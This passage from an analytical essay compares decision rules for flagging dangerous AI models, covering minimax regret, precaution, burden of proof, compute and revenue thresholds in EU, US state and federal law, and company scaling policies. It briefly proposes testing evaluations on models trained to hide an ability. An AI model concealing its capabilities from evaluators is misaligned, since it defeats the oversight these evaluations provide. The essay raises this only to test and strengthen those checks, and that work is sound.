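Minimax regret therefore favours the either-rule, although staging is better at two of the three values and has the lower average cost.

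This result assumes that the regulator knows the cost of a false alarm but is unsure about the cost of a miss. Suppose instead that a miss is known to cost $50 million and the cost of a false alarm is uncertain. A false alarm then costs $5 million at r = 10 and $100,000 at r = 500. If the cost of an evaluation changes in proportion to the cost of a false alarm, the largest regret is $922 million for the either-rule and only $28 million for staging, so minimax regret now favours staging. To use this criterion, the regulator therefore has to specify which of the two costs is uncertain, as well as the range of the ratio.

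### The dispute over minimax regret

Anderson and Zachary (2022) explain in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* why public planners like minimax regret. Its procedure is clear and needs no disputed probabilities, which helps officials avoid suspicion of favouring particular firms. It also gives weight to the scenarios in which the decision matters, whereas minimax can base the choice entirely on one disaster that is about equally bad whatever the planner does. In a simulation with two equally likely scenarios and three options with random costs between 0 and 1, the average cost was 0.329 under minimax regret and 0.343 under minimax.

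Manski defends the criterion by arguing that the largest regret measures how much a decision-maker can lose by not knowing the truth. If a procedure's largest regret is small, the procedure performs close to the best one in every case considered. In a later paper, *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), Manski adds that regret combines the probability of an error with the loss it causes. Conventional statistical tests limit the probability of one kind of error, regardless of the size of the loss.

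The best-known objection to minimax regret, raised by Herman Chernoff in 1954, is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose the regulator can either use the lower compute line, which costs 324, 444 and 1,794 units at the three values of r, or flag everyone, which costs 980. The largest regret is 814 for the lower line and 656 for flagging everyone, so the regulator flags everyone. Now add the higher line, which costs 149 units at r = 10 but 6,029 at r = 500. The regulator won't choose it, but its low cost at r = 10 raises the largest regret of flagging everyone to 831. The lower line's largest regret is still 814, so the regulator switches to the lower line.

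Anderson and Zachary prove that the minimax-regret criterion can be manipulated. Any option that is the single best in at least one scenario can become the minimax-regret choice if somebody adds another option with suitable costs. A developer who wanted a particular rule could therefore gain by proposing an alternative that nobody would adopt.

Manski replies that this kind of consistency matters only if violating it leads to worse results. If minimax regret gives a single answer, no other option does at least as well in every case. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) replaces Chernoff's condition with a weaker one that minimax regret satisfies. Under the weaker condition, adding options cannot change the choice among the original ones as long as the original list still contains a best option for every possible state of the world. This does not cover adding the higher compute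 line, because that line is better than both of the others at r = 10. The condition therefore stops useless proposals from changing the choice, but a proposal that is best in a single unlikely case can still change it.

A more practical problem is that the most extreme scenarios tend to decide the result. Zachary (2016), in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, proves that two scenarios are enough to determine it when the decision is a single quantity and costs are convex. The decision here is a choice among six procedures, but the extremes still decide it. Leaving out r = 50 does not change the result, even if the regulator thinks it is by far the most likely value. Lowering the top value from 500 to 400 changes the choice from the either-rule to staging. A regulator who uses minimax regret to avoid arbitrary probabilities may therefore end up choosing arbitrary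 end points instead.

British officials have used the method for years to set targets for electricity capacity, under the name "Least Worst Regret". According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Panel of Technical Experts Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026), the system operator prices a shortage by the value of the lost electricity and an excess by the cost of new capacity, using figures set more than ten years ago. The 2025 and 2026 analyses contained fewer scenarios than before, so the operator had to add a premium to the result to keep the same level of caution, even though the engineering is well understood. For 2027/28 the premium is 0.4 of the recommended 5.0 gigawatts. The panel supported the premium but asked for a more formal approach, and the operator is gradually replacing scenarios with probability distributions.

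Savage eventually preferred probabilities too. His *Foundations of Statistics* (1954) showed that a person whose choices satisfy certain consistency conditions acts as if minimising an expected loss. In the preface to the 1972 edition, he called personal probability the best key yet known to the valid uses of probability. Manski answers that people often can't state a probability they believe, and the controversy over how to choose one has not ended. It seems sensible for a regulator to calculate both criteria. The dispute doesn't matter if they lead to the same choice, and otherwise the regulator learns which values of r the decision depends on.

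### Precaution as a decision rule

Boyer-Kassem's *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* describes the precautionary principle as the view that if an activity could lead to a catastrophe, people should take measures against it even before science has fully established the cause. A regulator needs a more definite rule to choose between procedures. One candidate is the maximin criterion, which is to avoid the worst possible outcome. In the running case, this means flagging everyone as soon as the regulator admits that r might be above 625.

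The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a limited version of this rule, using conditions from John Rawls's work on justice. As Sunstein summarises them, the rule applies when decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care little about the potential gains from taking the risk, and find the worst outcome of the other options unacceptable. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. Whether the second condition holds depends on what a flag leads to. If developers only have to publish and report, society gives up little by flagging a harmless model, and the argument for flagging everyone is fairly strong. Society may give up a great deal if a flag keeps a model off the market.

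Sunstein's main objection to maximin is that precautions can be very costly, prevent large benefits, or create new risks of unknown probability. Someone who fears that an AI model will help terrorists and someone who fears losing a medical breakthrough can both appeal to the worst case. Maximin doesn't settle which of them is right unless they can compare the two losses.

Martin Peterson raises a separate, logical objection. As summarised in *Deep uncertainty and incommensurability* (2025), he argues that precise versions of the precautionary principle conflict with other accepted norms of rational choice. Boyer-Kassem disputes three of Peterson's premises and concludes that the argument fails. *There is no core to precaution* rejects Gardiner's project, arguing that no single decision rule can capture what people mean by precaution.

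The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives several readings of precaution, one of which treats it as a procedure instead of a formula. The OECD, writing about the risks of hydrogen, says deciding how much precaution to apply "is not a yes-or-no question" and recommends working in steps. This version is less open to Sunstein's objection, and it supports evaluating many models early and imposing heavy duties only on those the evaluation confirms as dangerous.

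### Looking for a better procedure

When two criteria disagree, a compromise may be better than either choice. Manski shows that a planner can reduce the largest regret by dividing a population between two treatments. If the regulator sends a random 40 percent of the flagged models to evaluation and acts directly on the other 60 percent, the largest regret falls to 111 units, from 184 for the either-rule and 276 for staging. But this is another lottery, in which chance decides how developers with identical results are treated.

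The regulator can do better by treating models differently depending on the evidence. Under the two-cut-off rule from the discussion of staging, it acts directly on models that both signals flag and evaluates those that only one flags. With more evaluators, it could also evaluate the models that neither signal flags.

| Procedure | Evaluations | Cost at r = 10 | Cost at r = 50 | Cost at r = 500 | Average |
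|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged | 249 | 58 | 143 | 1,106 | 436 |
| Either-rule | 0 | 242 | 290 | 830 | 454 |
| Flag if both signals are positive, evaluate if one is | 223 | 64 | 127 | 838 | 343 |
| Flag if both signals are positive, evaluate all others | 974 | 165 | 182 | 380 | 243 |

With about 250 evaluations available, the third procedure is best under both criteria. At each value of r, it costs at most 8 units more than the best of the original six. If the regulator can evaluate 974 models without paying more for each, both criteria favour the fourth. The disagreement between staging and the either-rule arose largely because the list of options was too short, so it is worth looking for more before arguing about how to choose among them.

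### Which estimates to improve first

The regulator could gather more information before choosing a procedure. The value of that information is the expected cost of choosing now minus the expected cost of choosing after learning it. Information has value only if it could change the choice, so the most uncertain estimate is not always the one most worth improving.

With the original six procedures and three equally likely values of r, a regulator that doesn't know r would choose staging, for an expected 436 units. If it could learn r first, it would use staging if r were 10 or 50 and the either-rule if r were 500, for an average of 344. For one population of 1,000 models, learning r is worth 92 units, and no study of r can be worth more. If the regulator can also use the third procedure in the last table, learning r is worth only about 4 units, because that procedure is nearly the best at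 all three values.

The best choice changes if the quality of the evaluation is also uncertain. Suppose its sensitivity is equally likely to be 0.95 or 0.70, and the regulator can run about 250 evaluations. The either-rule now has the lowest average cost, at 454 units, because it doesn't rely on the evaluation.

- Learning the evaluation's sensitivity would save 56 units.
- Learning r would save 95 units.
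- Learning both would save 96 units.

Once the regulator knows r, knowing the sensitivity as well barely helps it choose a procedure. If r is 10 or 50, evaluating the models that only one signal flags is worthwhile even at the lower sensitivity, and if r is 500, the either-rule is the best choice or very close to it.

The regulator may do better to start with the evaluation's sensitivity than with r, because sensitivity is easier to test. Much of the uncertainty about r comes from rare catastrophes and disagreement about values, and no study is likely to resolve either soon, although the regulator only needs enough evidence to tell whether r is nearer to 50 or 500. To test sensitivity, evaluators could examine 20 models that experts already know to be dangerous, without being told which they are, and the regulator would rely on the evaluation only if it caught at least 18. This would save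 47 of the possible 56 units, or $47 million if a false alarm costs $1 million. Few models are known to be dangerous, so the test might have to use models that researchers have trained to hide an ability.

A procedure can be chosen before the base rate is known precisely. If r is 50 and the number of dangerous models is equally likely to be 2 or 20, learning the true number is worth only about 5 units, because some form of staging has the lowest cost in both cases. A better estimate would be worth more if the true number might be above 75, where the either-rule costs less than staging.

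Sunstein quotes 2003 guidance from the US Office of Management and Budget to federal agencies, which suggested that an agency short of data might defer a decision but warned that delay is costly too. In the running case, a regulator who flagged no models while waiting for a study would lose an expected 3,733 units per 1,000 models, against 454 under the either-rule. Even complete knowledge of r and of the evaluation's sensitivity would save only 96 units. The regulator should therefore adopt the either-rule now, test the evaluation while the rule is in force, and start evaluating flagged models if the results are good.

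## Turning the procedure into a legal rule or company policy

A regulator must write the chosen procedure so that developers can tell whether it applies and courts can enforce it. In a statute, the either-rule joins conditions with "or", the both-rule joins them with "and", and a developer's right to contest a flag works as a "not". Writing the law as a logical formula makes it easier to see which errors it still allows.

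### Bright lines and case-by-case standards

The drafter has to decide how much to settle in advance. A bright line, such as a compute threshold, specifies which models the law covers, while a standard, such as a duty to avoid unreasonable risk, leaves an official or a judge to decide each case.

Frederick Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) explains why bright-line rules make both kinds of error. A rule has a purpose, but its wording picks out an easily recognised feature that matches the purpose only roughly. A restaurant that bans dogs so that nobody disturbs its customers will turn away a quiet guide dog and admit a noisy child. In Schauer's terms, the rule is over-inclusive in the first case, a false alarm, and under-inclusive in the second, a miss. Schauer still defends rules, because officials who decide every case by the rule's purpose make mistakes too. A rule is worth having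 when those mistakes would be worse than the errors the rule produces.

According to Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), a rule takes more work to design because somebody has to decide its content before any case arises. A standard takes more work to apply because developers have to guess what it requires and officials have to work that out again in each case. Rules are therefore better suited to frequent, similar decisions, and standards to rare, varied ones.

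In the invented population of 1,000 models, the purest standard would be a full evaluation of every model. When r (the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm) is 50, its total cost is 199 units, compared with 398 for the compute line called signal A. Full evaluation keeps the lower total as long as each evaluation costs less than about 0.3 units, three times the figure assumed so far. But a broad screen followed by evaluation costs only 143 units. Kaplow's argument helps explain why, since sorting a thousand models is a frequent, repetitive task that suits a rule, while judging the few hundred that remain is closer to a series of individual decisions.

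With a bright line, a developer also knows before training starts which duties will follow. Under a pure standard, the developer of a large model would learn this only after paying for the training.

### The European presumption, rebuttal and designation

The European Union's AI Act joins a bright line to two kinds of individual decision. Its rule for general-purpose models with systemic risk comes to this:

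(compute > 10^25 AND no successful rebuttal) OR designation by the Commission

The legal test is whether a model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models, and a model that crosses the compute threshold is presumed to meet it. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the test, or of learning that it will. The developer may then argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

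Designation works in the other direction. The Commission can classify a model below the line on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for this:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the amount of training compute
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or biological sequences
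- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomously the model can act
- its reach in the European market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users have access
- the number of registered end-users

The annex attaches no weights to these criteria, so this part of the rule is a standard. A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if there are new reasons.

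The rebuttal is meant to remove false alarms, and the designation is meant to remove misses. Suppose that signal A is the compute line in the invented population, and that rebuttals succeed for 60 percent of the harmless models it flags and 5 percent of the dangerous ones. This removes about 59 false alarms and adds 0.7 misses. Rebuttals don't affect the six dangerous models below the line, because signal A doesn't flag them.

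The way the regulator searches the 888 unflagged models affects how many of those six it finds. The comparison below uses the same full evaluation as before and excludes the cost of preparing and reading rebuttals.

| Rule | Misses | False alarms | Cost at r = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line alone | 6.0 | 98 | 398 |
| With rebuttal | 6.7 | 39 | 374 |
| With rebuttal, and 20 unflagged models evaluated at random | 6.6 | 40 | 371 |
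| With rebuttal, and 20 evaluated after a positive capability test | 6.0 | 40 | 344 |
| With rebuttal, and all 137 with a positive capability test evaluated | 2.1 | 46 | 167 |

If nobody uses the power to designate models, the loss stays at 374 units, and evaluating twenty models at random hardly changes it. Nearly all the benefit comes from giving every unflagged model a cheap test and following up the positive results. If a legislature grants the power without the staff and access needed for this work, regulators will still miss dangerous models that the statute allows them to designate.

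The duty to notify makes the problem worse because it brings in information only about models that meet the condition. If a dangerous model falls below the threshold, the Commission has to learn about it from its own monitoring, the scientific panel or the press. Some of the Annex XIII criteria, such as benchmark results, are often public, but others, such as the quality of the training data, may be known only to the developer. A drafter could reduce this gap by requiring developers of models well below the main threshold to submit a short standard test result. Because this duty is light, it can have a low cut-off.

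Designation also applies only to general-purpose models. A narrow tool for designing proteins may fall outside the definition however dangerous it is, in which case the Commission could not bring it under this part of the Act.

The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. Outsiders can use the list to see which models carry the duties, but they couldn't tell a model with an accepted rebuttal from one that never reached the threshold, because neither would be listed. Publishing the reasons for each accepted rebuttal, without the trade secrets, would let other researchers look for the mistakes represented by the 5 percent in the example.

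### Who should carry the burden of proof

A rebuttal procedure needs a rule for cases where there is little evidence. A model with no evidence beyond the flag stays flagged if the developer carries the burden of proof, and is cleared if the regulator does. The cut-off of 1/(1 + r) can also settle who should carry it. A model that signal A flags has a 12.5 percent chance of being dangerous, and comparing that figure with the cut-off shows whether the flag alone is enough to impose the duty at stake. The three duties below and their values of r come from the earlier discussion of pricing.

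| Duty | r | Cut-off | Who should carry the burden | Evidence needed to change the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and report | 100 | 1% | Developer | 14 times likelier from a harmless model |
| Evaluate and reduce risks | 50 | 2% | Developer | 7 times likelier from a harmless model |
| Stay off the market | 5 | 17% | Regulator | 1.4 times likelier from a dangerous model |

The last column follows from the odds. After a flag from signal A, the odds that the model is dangerous are 1 to 7, and at r = 50 the regulator should release the model from its duties only when those odds fall below 1 to 50. The developer's evidence must therefore cut the odds by a factor of about seven. A full evaluation that finds nothing cuts them by a factor of 19, which is enough. A good result on the ordinary capability test cuts them by a factor of only about four, so it should not be enough on its own.

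The same flag can thus justify putting the burden on the developer for one duty and on the regulator for another. The European Act puts it on the developer, which suits a duty to evaluate a model and reduce its risks, but would suit a ban poorly unless a second signal had also raised the probability of danger.

The same arrangement also makes practical sense because the developer has the model, the training records and the engineers, and can usually produce evidence more cheaply than the Commission can. When developers of harmless models can easily prove their case, a failure to do so is some evidence that the model is dangerous. In the example, 25 percent of the models whose developers fail are dangerous, twice the rate among all flagged models. This inference is unfair to a small company that can't afford the tests, so a regulator who wants to draw it should offer to pay for them.

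A developer who chooses the evaluator can greatly weaken the evidence. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, warns in its *Advanced AI Framework* of "evaluator shopping", in which companies seek the least demanding evaluator. Suppose a developer quietly hires three evaluators, whose errors are independent, and submits whichever report is favourable. Each would wrongly clear a dangerous model 5 percent of the time, but the chance that at least one does is 14 percent. A favourable report then cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of seven instead of 19, and just fails the test at r = 50. The framework proposes having agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and assigning highly rated ones at random. Requiring developers to disclose every evaluation they commission would also help.

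The regulator bears the burden of proof for designation, and that burden should not be heavy. The odds that an unflagged model is dangerous are 1 to 147, so at r = 50, evidence is enough to justify the duties if it is about three times as likely to come from a dangerous model as from a harmless one. A positive capability test meets this standard. If a statute required proof of danger before any designation, most of the dangerous models that the proxy misses would stay undesignated.

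### Revenue tests in state law

American legislatures have generally used a higher compute line and added a financial test. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces the high compute lines to President Biden's executive order and notes that American bills often use compute cost or revenue thresholds as well. California's SB 53, New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are the three state laws of this kind, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) confirms that all three states have enacted them. They have two tiers:

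Basic duties: compute > 10^26

Strict duties: compute > 10^26 AND annual revenue > $500 million

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison of state and federal texts, developers in the basic tier must report serious safety incidents and publish a transparency report when they release a new model. Those in the strict tier must also write, publish and regularly review a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Illinois also requires them to undergo independent audits.

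The revenue test in SB 53 appears only in the definition of a "large" developer, so a small company that uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model still has the basic duties. Supporters have sometimes described the test as a complete exemption. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that SB 53 "is written to exempt any company with an annual gross revenue below $500M".

Revenue measures how easily a company can bear a duty, but it carries little or no information about how dangerous the company's model is. Adding it to the compute test makes a both-rule with only one useful signal of danger. Suppose that 60 percent of the models above signal A's line come from large companies, and that this share is the same for dangerous and harmless models. The strict duties then reach 8.4 dangerous models and miss 11.6, with 59 false alarms. The higher compute line misses 12 but produces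 only 29 false alarms, so raising the line sorts models by danger much better than adding a revenue test.

A revenue test can still be right, because an unnecessary duty may do more damage to a small company.

1. The test exempts 5.6 dangerous models and 39.2 harmless ones.
2. At r = 50, the extra misses cost 5.6 × 50 = 280 units.
3. If a false alarm costs k units when it falls on a small company, the exemption saves 39.2 × k.
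4. The exemption is worthwhile if k is above 280/39.2, or about 7.

An unnecessary duty would therefore have to do about seven times as much damage at a small company as at a large one. That is plausible if the duty would drive the company out of business or delay its only product by several months, but much less plausible if the duty is to write and publish a document. The required multiple is lower if small companies' models do less harm, for instance because they have fewer users. If a miss at a small company is half as bad as one at a large company, k needs to be above about 3.6.

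Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* gave a slightly different reason for exemptions, which was to avoid burdening start-ups and small developers "with models at low risk". Its example cut-offs included annual revenue of around $100 million, or research or capital spending of about $1 billion a year. This reasoning assumes that small developers' models are low-risk, which regulators still have to establish. Most of these models are low-risk, but most also fall below the compute threshold, so the exemption matters only for the few above it.

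Revenue is also a poor measure of size for a young AI company. By the estimate used earlier, the computing for a run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million. Investors can pay for that long before the company has any customers. A company that raises $5 billion and sells nothing would have only the basic duties in all three states.

### The federal proposals

Congress considered several federal versions of this design in 2026. The earliest, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, would have applied even its basic tier only to developers with at least $50 million in gross revenue. A laboratory with no sales would therefore have had no duties under the draft, whatever it trained. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the state laws have no revenue condition for their basic tier.

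The 22 July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) removed that condition and set up three tiers. The money figures are totals over the previous 36 months.

Frontier developer: compute > 10^26

Large: compute > 10^26 AND revenue > $50 million AND AI spending ≥ $1 billion

Very large: compute > 10^26 AND revenue > $5 billion AND AI spending ≥ $10 billion

The compute figure includes later fine-tuning and other substantial modifications by the developer. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk, and have an outside auditor check each year that they do. For very large developers, a licensed organisation also judges whether the framework is good enough. It applies a standard rather than a bright-line rule, requiring a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

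Because "and" joins the revenue and spending tests, a company must meet both to count as a large developer. A laboratory that had spent $6 billion in three years but earned only $15 million would not qualify. Replacing "and" with "or" would include it, but would also include companies that earn $50 million and have trained a model above the line without spending heavily.

The July text states the aim of a threshold unusually well. It requires officials to set each one at the level best calculated to include the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude those that don't. But it only allows them to raise the thresholds, which can remove false alarms but can't bring in dangerous models or developers that the thresholds miss.

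Two other proposals attach heavier consequences. The SAFE AI Act, which its sponsors outlined on 19 November 2026, would include civil penalties and a targeted emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, and would let states adopt stronger rules (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before the release of an advanced model. None of the three bills was law in early December, when Transformer's survey *The strongest AI bills yet* described the SAFE AI Act as a discussion draft and the FRONTIER Act as revised since the summer.

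A prior-approval requirement keeps every covered model off the market while officials examine it, so it needs a different definition of covered models from a duty to report. Signal A's flags, for example, would not justify a long hold at r = 5. A drafter who reused a reporting law's compute threshold would hold too many harmless models, unless the reviews were quick or a release could not be undone. By contrast, an emergency power delays nothing until someone invokes it, so, like designation, it depends on someone noticing the danger.

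### The dispute over a line at 10^25

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, which the company published in June 2026, proposes a lower compute line with a different financial test:

compute > 10^25 AND (annual AI revenue > $500 million OR annual AI research spending > $1 billion)

Anthropic adds that a capability-based test may make sense later, if dangerous models come to need less compute. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, called the bill a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

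David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the compute line the next day. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued on 30 November that leading models now use about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed line. In his view, developers of much weaker models would bear costs that rich laboratories can absorb more easily, which would protect those laboratories from competition.

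Amodei answered the general charge in August, before the draft leaked. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) quotes a post in which Amodei said Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He pointed out that many of the rules Anthropic had supported exempted companies below a certain revenue or spending level.

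Whether this answers Sacks depends on the part of the formula after "and". The examples below show how four hypothetical developers would fare under the different definitions.

| Developer | EU AI Act | State laws | FRONTIER Act, July text | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established laboratory: 10^27 operations, $10 billion revenue and $15 billion spending a year | Covered | Strict duties | Very large | Covered |
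| Investor-funded laboratory: 5 × 10^26, $5 million revenue, $2 billion spending | Covered | Basic duties | Lowest tier | Covered |
| Start-up: 3 × 10^25, $40 million revenue, $200 million spending | Covered, unless it rebuts | None | None | Not covered |
| Small company: 10^24, little revenue, general-purpose model with dangerous biological skills | Only if designated | None | None | Not covered |

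The start-up in the third row is the kind of company Sacks wants to protect, and the framework does not cover it. The objection applies better to the European law, which has the same compute threshold but no financial test. 陈 (2026), in *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, a Chinese commentary on the draft, counts only five companies that now meet both the framework's conditions: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI.

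The "eventually" in Sacks's objection is harder to answer. The framework adjusts its revenue figure for inflation but not for the growth of the AI industry, and 10^25 operations of computing cost only about $7 million. A software company with $600 million in AI revenue could be covered after training a model a hundred times smaller than the leaders'. In a few years, there may be many such companies. They could afford to comply, but the duties would do little good if their models were harmless.

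Raising the threshold to 10^26 would exempt most of these companies. It would also exempt smaller models from the five large laboratories, including distilled ones that had learned from a more dangerous model. Exempting those models would save the laboratories little work, because a laboratory that is already covered has to publish a safety framework and regular risk reports anyway. The framework requires a new system card (a document on a model's capabilities and risks) only when a covered model is materially more capable than earlier ones or has materially weaker safeguards. A European-style rebuttal would fit the problem better than a higher threshold. A mid-sized company could show that its model was harmless, and the large laboratories' smaller models would stay covered.

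Safety advocates attacked the same draft for the opposite error. Their complaint was about its provisions for stopping a model, not about its coverage. As 陈 describes them, the government could halt a model only under these conditions:

foreseeable and imminent risk AND (damage above $1 billion OR more than 50 people dead or seriously injured) AND (biological weapons OR loss of control OR cyberattack)

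The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal judge, and no other agency could stop a frontier model on its own. An independent evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to report it to the department within 72 hours. According to Chen, no AI incident disclosed so far would have met the conditions.

A rule that requires many conditions to be met misses many dangerous models even when each condition works well. Suppose a dangerous model is stopped only if five conditions are met: an evaluator notices the risk, the risk counts as imminent, the harm is large enough, the cause is on the list, and the judge agrees. If each condition is met by 80 percent of the dangerous models that met the previous ones, the procedure stops 33 percent of all dangerous models. At 90 percent per condition, it stops 59 percent.

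In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. Mowshowitz wants the government to be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards, because some AI accidents can't be undone. Cimino replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, but agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses it. He said the harm figures came directly from California law and probably needed re-evaluating. California uses those figures to define the risks that developers must assess and report on, whereas the draft would have made them a condition for stopping a model, a different duty with different consequences. Anthropic said on 20 October that it would revise the draft,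 as reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The two criticisms don't contradict each other, since a sensible staged rule can have both a low compute threshold and a demanding test for blocking. The test for blocking still has to be one that a dangerous model would usually meet.

### Company frameworks and the default when danger cannot be ruled out

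AI companies write staged rules for themselves, with an early-warning result that leads to a fuller evaluation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, now in its third iteration, is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The second version, from October 2024, set out the stages in a form that is easy to write as a formula. A model needed a comprehensive assessment under this condition:

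effective compute up at least fourfold OR six months of accumulated improvements

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods, including fine-tuning and other ways of getting more from an existing model. The rule applies when either condition is met, which suits a first stage. The second condition also covers a model that has become more capable without a new training run, which a fixed compute threshold would miss.

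The comprehensive assessment then required Anthropic to act as though a model had reached a dangerous level of capability unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below that level. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter protections because it could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could give serious help with biological or similar weapons. It had not established that the model could do so.

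OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* uses different names for similar stages. A result above an automated test's "indicator threshold" suggests that the model may have reached a dangerous level. OpenAI can then check the finding with slower, more expensive studies called "deep dives", and an internal safety group advises the company's leadership. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology as a precaution, without definite evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm.

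Neither company could apply "cannot be ruled out" literally, because the probability of danger is never zero, so every model would need the strictest safeguards. The phrase stands for a low probability cut-off that the company has not stated. That cut-off should be much lower for requiring safeguards than for withholding a model, and using one phrase for both decisions hides this difference. A company could make its policy clearer by stating how strong the evidence of safety must be to avoid each consequence.

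A company can also rewrite a voluntary policy when it becomes inconvenient. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would limit this by requiring large developers to follow the framework they publish and to justify any material change within 30 days. Each developer would still choose the thresholds in its framework, and the annual audit would check whether the developer follows the framework, not whether the thresholds are right. An outside organisation would judge the thresholds only for very large developers.

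## Keeping the rule effective as developers adapt and technology moves

A rule's error rates can change after it takes effect, even if its text stays the same. Developers respond to the rule, for instance by designing a product to stay below a cut-off. Technical progress also changes how dangerous a system with a given proxy value is, whether or not developers respond to the rule.

### One way out or several

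A developer can escape a both-rule by falling short on one criterion, but must fall short on all of them to escape an either-rule. Suppose that, in the invented population of 1,000 models, 30 percent of the developers whose models would exceed the compute line (signal A) stay below it without making their models any less dangerous. In a worse case, 30 percent also do this on the capability test (signal B), independently of the first group. The cost ratio is r = 50.

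| Response | Both-rule: misses, false alarms | Cost | Either-rule: misses, false alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8, 15 | 455 | 1.2, 230 | 290 |
| 30% get under the compute line | 12.2, 10 | 618 | 2.0, 205 | 307 |
| 30% get under each line | 14.5, 7 | 733 | 4.5, 164 | 389 |

When some developers get under the compute threshold, the both-rule's loss rises by 164 units and the either-rule's by only 17, because signal B still flags four in five of the dangerous models that signal A misses. This response can also change which rule is better. At r = 20, the both-rule has the lower loss if no developers respond (191 units against 254), but the either-rule has the lower loss in the worse case (254 against 297).

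The either-rule loses much of this advantage if a single step can lower both readings without making the model less dangerous. Training a smaller, weaker model also lowers both readings, but it reduces the danger, which is what the regulator wants. A regulator should therefore prefer two signals that no single step can lower together while leaving the danger unchanged.

### The chip export controls

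American limits on selling AI chips to China began as a both-rule. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence for chips that met this condition:

transfer rate ≥ 600 gigabytes per second AND processing performance ≥ 4,800

Processing performance is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 4,800 and therefore reaches the threshold. The transfer rate is how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, which matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips. Officials reviewed most licence applications with a presumption of denial.

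Nvidia's A100 met both criteria, with a performance of 4,992 and a transfer rate of 600. In November 2022, a month after the rule appeared, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same performance but a transfer rate of 400. Nvidia could export the A800 without a licence because it did not meet both criteria. Slower links make large training runs less efficient, so the rule still had some effect.

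The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), published that October, reported that some chips outside the first rule offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It dropped the transfer rate and covered chips that met a new condition:

performance ≥ 4,800 OR (performance ≥ 1,600 AND performance density ≥ 5.92)

Performance density is performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The Bureau added it so that buyers could not replace one restricted chip with several smaller ones with the same combined power. At a performance of 1,600, a chip reaches the density line if its area is 270 square millimetres or less. To stay under that line at the same performance, a chip needs more silicon, which costs money, whereas slowing the A100's links had not reduced its processing power.

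Dropping a criterion also made the rule cover more harmless products, including some gaming chips that calculate quickly but have slow links, which the first rule had not covered. The Bureau therefore exempted chips below 4,800 that their makers neither design nor market for data centres, and required only a notification for a few stronger gaming chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* describes the same arrangement for data-centre chips just below the main threshold. After a notification, officials had 25 days to decide whether the sale needed a licence, so these chips fell in an undecided zone like the one used in staged screening.

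For chips with a density between 1.6 and 3.2, the zone began at a performance of 2,400. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a density of about 2.9 and a performance of about 2,370, just below that threshold. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia directly that the H20 needed a licence, and the company warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments. The power to act against a single product, like the European power to designate a model, lets regulators catch products that a published threshold misses, but the developer may learn of the decision only after building the product.

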